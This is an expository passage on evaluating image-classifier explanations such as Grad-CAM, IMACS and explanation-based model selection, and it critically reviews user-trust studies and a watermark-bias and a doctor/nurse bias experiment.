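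Finding images on which models disagree normally requires running many models. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* that one model can be enough to estimate where others will differ. For each image, they found the 50 most similar training photographs according to each of several models, and measured how many of those photographs the models had in common. A small network then predicted this overlap from a single model's internal representation. Its predictions correlated with the measured overlap at 0.70 to 0.77, depending on the model. Models with little overlap on an image represent it differently, but they may still give it the same label or similar heatmaps.

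A difference on one image may also be due to chance. *IMACS* (Schoop, Wedin and colleagues, 2021) compares two networks' explanations across many images. The researchers trained one flower classifier on ordinary photographs and another on photographs with a watermark on half of the sunflowers. On a test set with watermarks on half of all the flowers, the first classified 95.1 per cent of images correctly and the second 79.6 per cent.

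IMACS takes 100 images for each network, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect decisions of each kind. It cuts them into squares, scores the most important squares for each network and groups squares that look alike. One group consisted almost entirely of watermarks, whose scores were high for the second network and centred on zero for the first. The difference between the explanations had a known cause, and the drop in accuracy confirmed it independently.

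### Reliability or tidier heatmaps

Selvaraju and colleagues asked whether people could tell a better network from a worse one by looking only at their heatmaps. They fine-tuned AlexNet and VGG16 on the same photographs of everyday objects. VGG16 was more accurate, scoring 79.1 to AlexNet's 69.2 on a standard measure. They used only images that both networks had labelled correctly, so people couldn't use the predictions to tell which network was better.

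Fifty-four crowdworkers saw one heatmap from AlexNet and one from VGG16, without being told which was which, and rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable) to +2 (VGG16 clearly more reliable). The average rating was 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that their heatmaps can help users to trust the network that generalises better.

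People preferred the better network, but the heatmaps may have looked different for reasons unrelated to reliability. AlexNet's first filters are larger than VGG16's and move in bigger steps, so VGG16's heatmaps could be sharper regardless of what the network had learned. Guided Backpropagation alone produced about four fifths of the preference, and in the later randomisation tests its heatmaps barely depended on a network's learned weights.

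When a study compares only one pair of networks, any visible feature that favours VGG16 will look like a sign of reliability. Showing people heatmaps from untrained versions of both networks would be a simple control. If they still preferred VGG16, they would be responding to the layout of its heatmaps. Students in an experiment by Bhusal and colleagues gave higher trust ratings to tidier heatmaps from less accurate networks, which makes it more likely that layout explains the preference.

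Other studies found similar preferences when there was only one network. In *Grad-CAM++* (2017), Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues showed 13 people two heatmaps from the same VGG-16 for each of 250 images and asked which better described the object. Grad-CAM++ got 110 points and Grad-CAM 56, with the rest tied, which they interpret as greater trust in the model. In *Evaluating the performance of the LIME and Grad-CAM explanation methods* (2020), ten people compared explanations of one network that recognised LEGO bricks, and 80 per cent on average said that Grad-CAM made them trust the system more than LIME did. Both explanations were of the same network, so the extra trust cannot have reflected a difference in reliability.

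### Choosing a model by its explanations

If two models are equally accurate, it seems sensible to prefer the one that relies on the right evidence. Jia, Frank and colleagues, in *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, give the example of seven networks that all correctly detected kahikatea, a New Zealand conifer, in the same photograph but had quite different heatmaps. They proposed choosing models by

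$$\text{score} = \alpha\cdot\text{accuracy} + (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{explanation quality}$$

One paper defined explanation quality as the probability that a random pixel inside an expert's outline has a higher heatmap score than a random pixel outside it. A heatmap of random scores would average 0.5 on this measure.

Across the seven networks, the eight correlations between accuracy and explanation quality ranged from 0.52 to 0.79, depending on the dataset and the explanation method. With only seven networks, just one of these correlations is statistically significant at the usual level. Every network classified more than 92 per cent of the tree photographs correctly, but explanation quality on them ranged from 0.47 to 0.63, so many heatmaps hardly located the trees.

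For the selection experiment, Jia and colleagues used small training and validation sets, saved each network at 50 stages of training and used the score to choose one stage. They repeated this ten times. The table shows the chosen models' percentage accuracy on new photographs.

| Network | Accuracy only, α = 1 | Both, α = 0.7 | Explanation quality only, α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 81.2 | 82.1 | 80.0 |
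| DenseNet | 82.4 | 83.2 | 81.4 |
| Inception-V3 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 76.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 82.7 | 83.0 | 83.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 83.4 | 83.5 | 82.6 |
| SqueezeNet | 82.0 | 81.4 | 77.3 |
| VGG-11 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 83.7 |

Jia and colleagues report that consulting explanations helped every network except SqueezeNet. This is true if one picks the best α for each network after seeing the results, but a developer would have to fix α in advance. With α set to 0.7, the average gain is 0.25 percentage points, or about one photograph in a test set of 374. Explanation quality alone was usually a worse guide than accuracy. Jia and colleagues also chose between stages of one network's training, so their experiment doesn't show that explanations help in choosing between architectures.

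Using the experts' outlines to judge a model is more defensible than using them to judge an explanation method, because the developer wants a model that relies on the tree. But a heatmap may miss the tree because the model is bad or because the explanation is unfaithful, and the model gets a lower score in both cases.

In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, and it was right on 82 per cent of the test images. Its Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After they added images of male nurses and female doctors to the training set, the new network was right on 90 per cent of a more balanced test set. The heatmaps suggested what to change, and the test accuracy was a reason to prefer the new network regardless of how its heatmaps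 looked.
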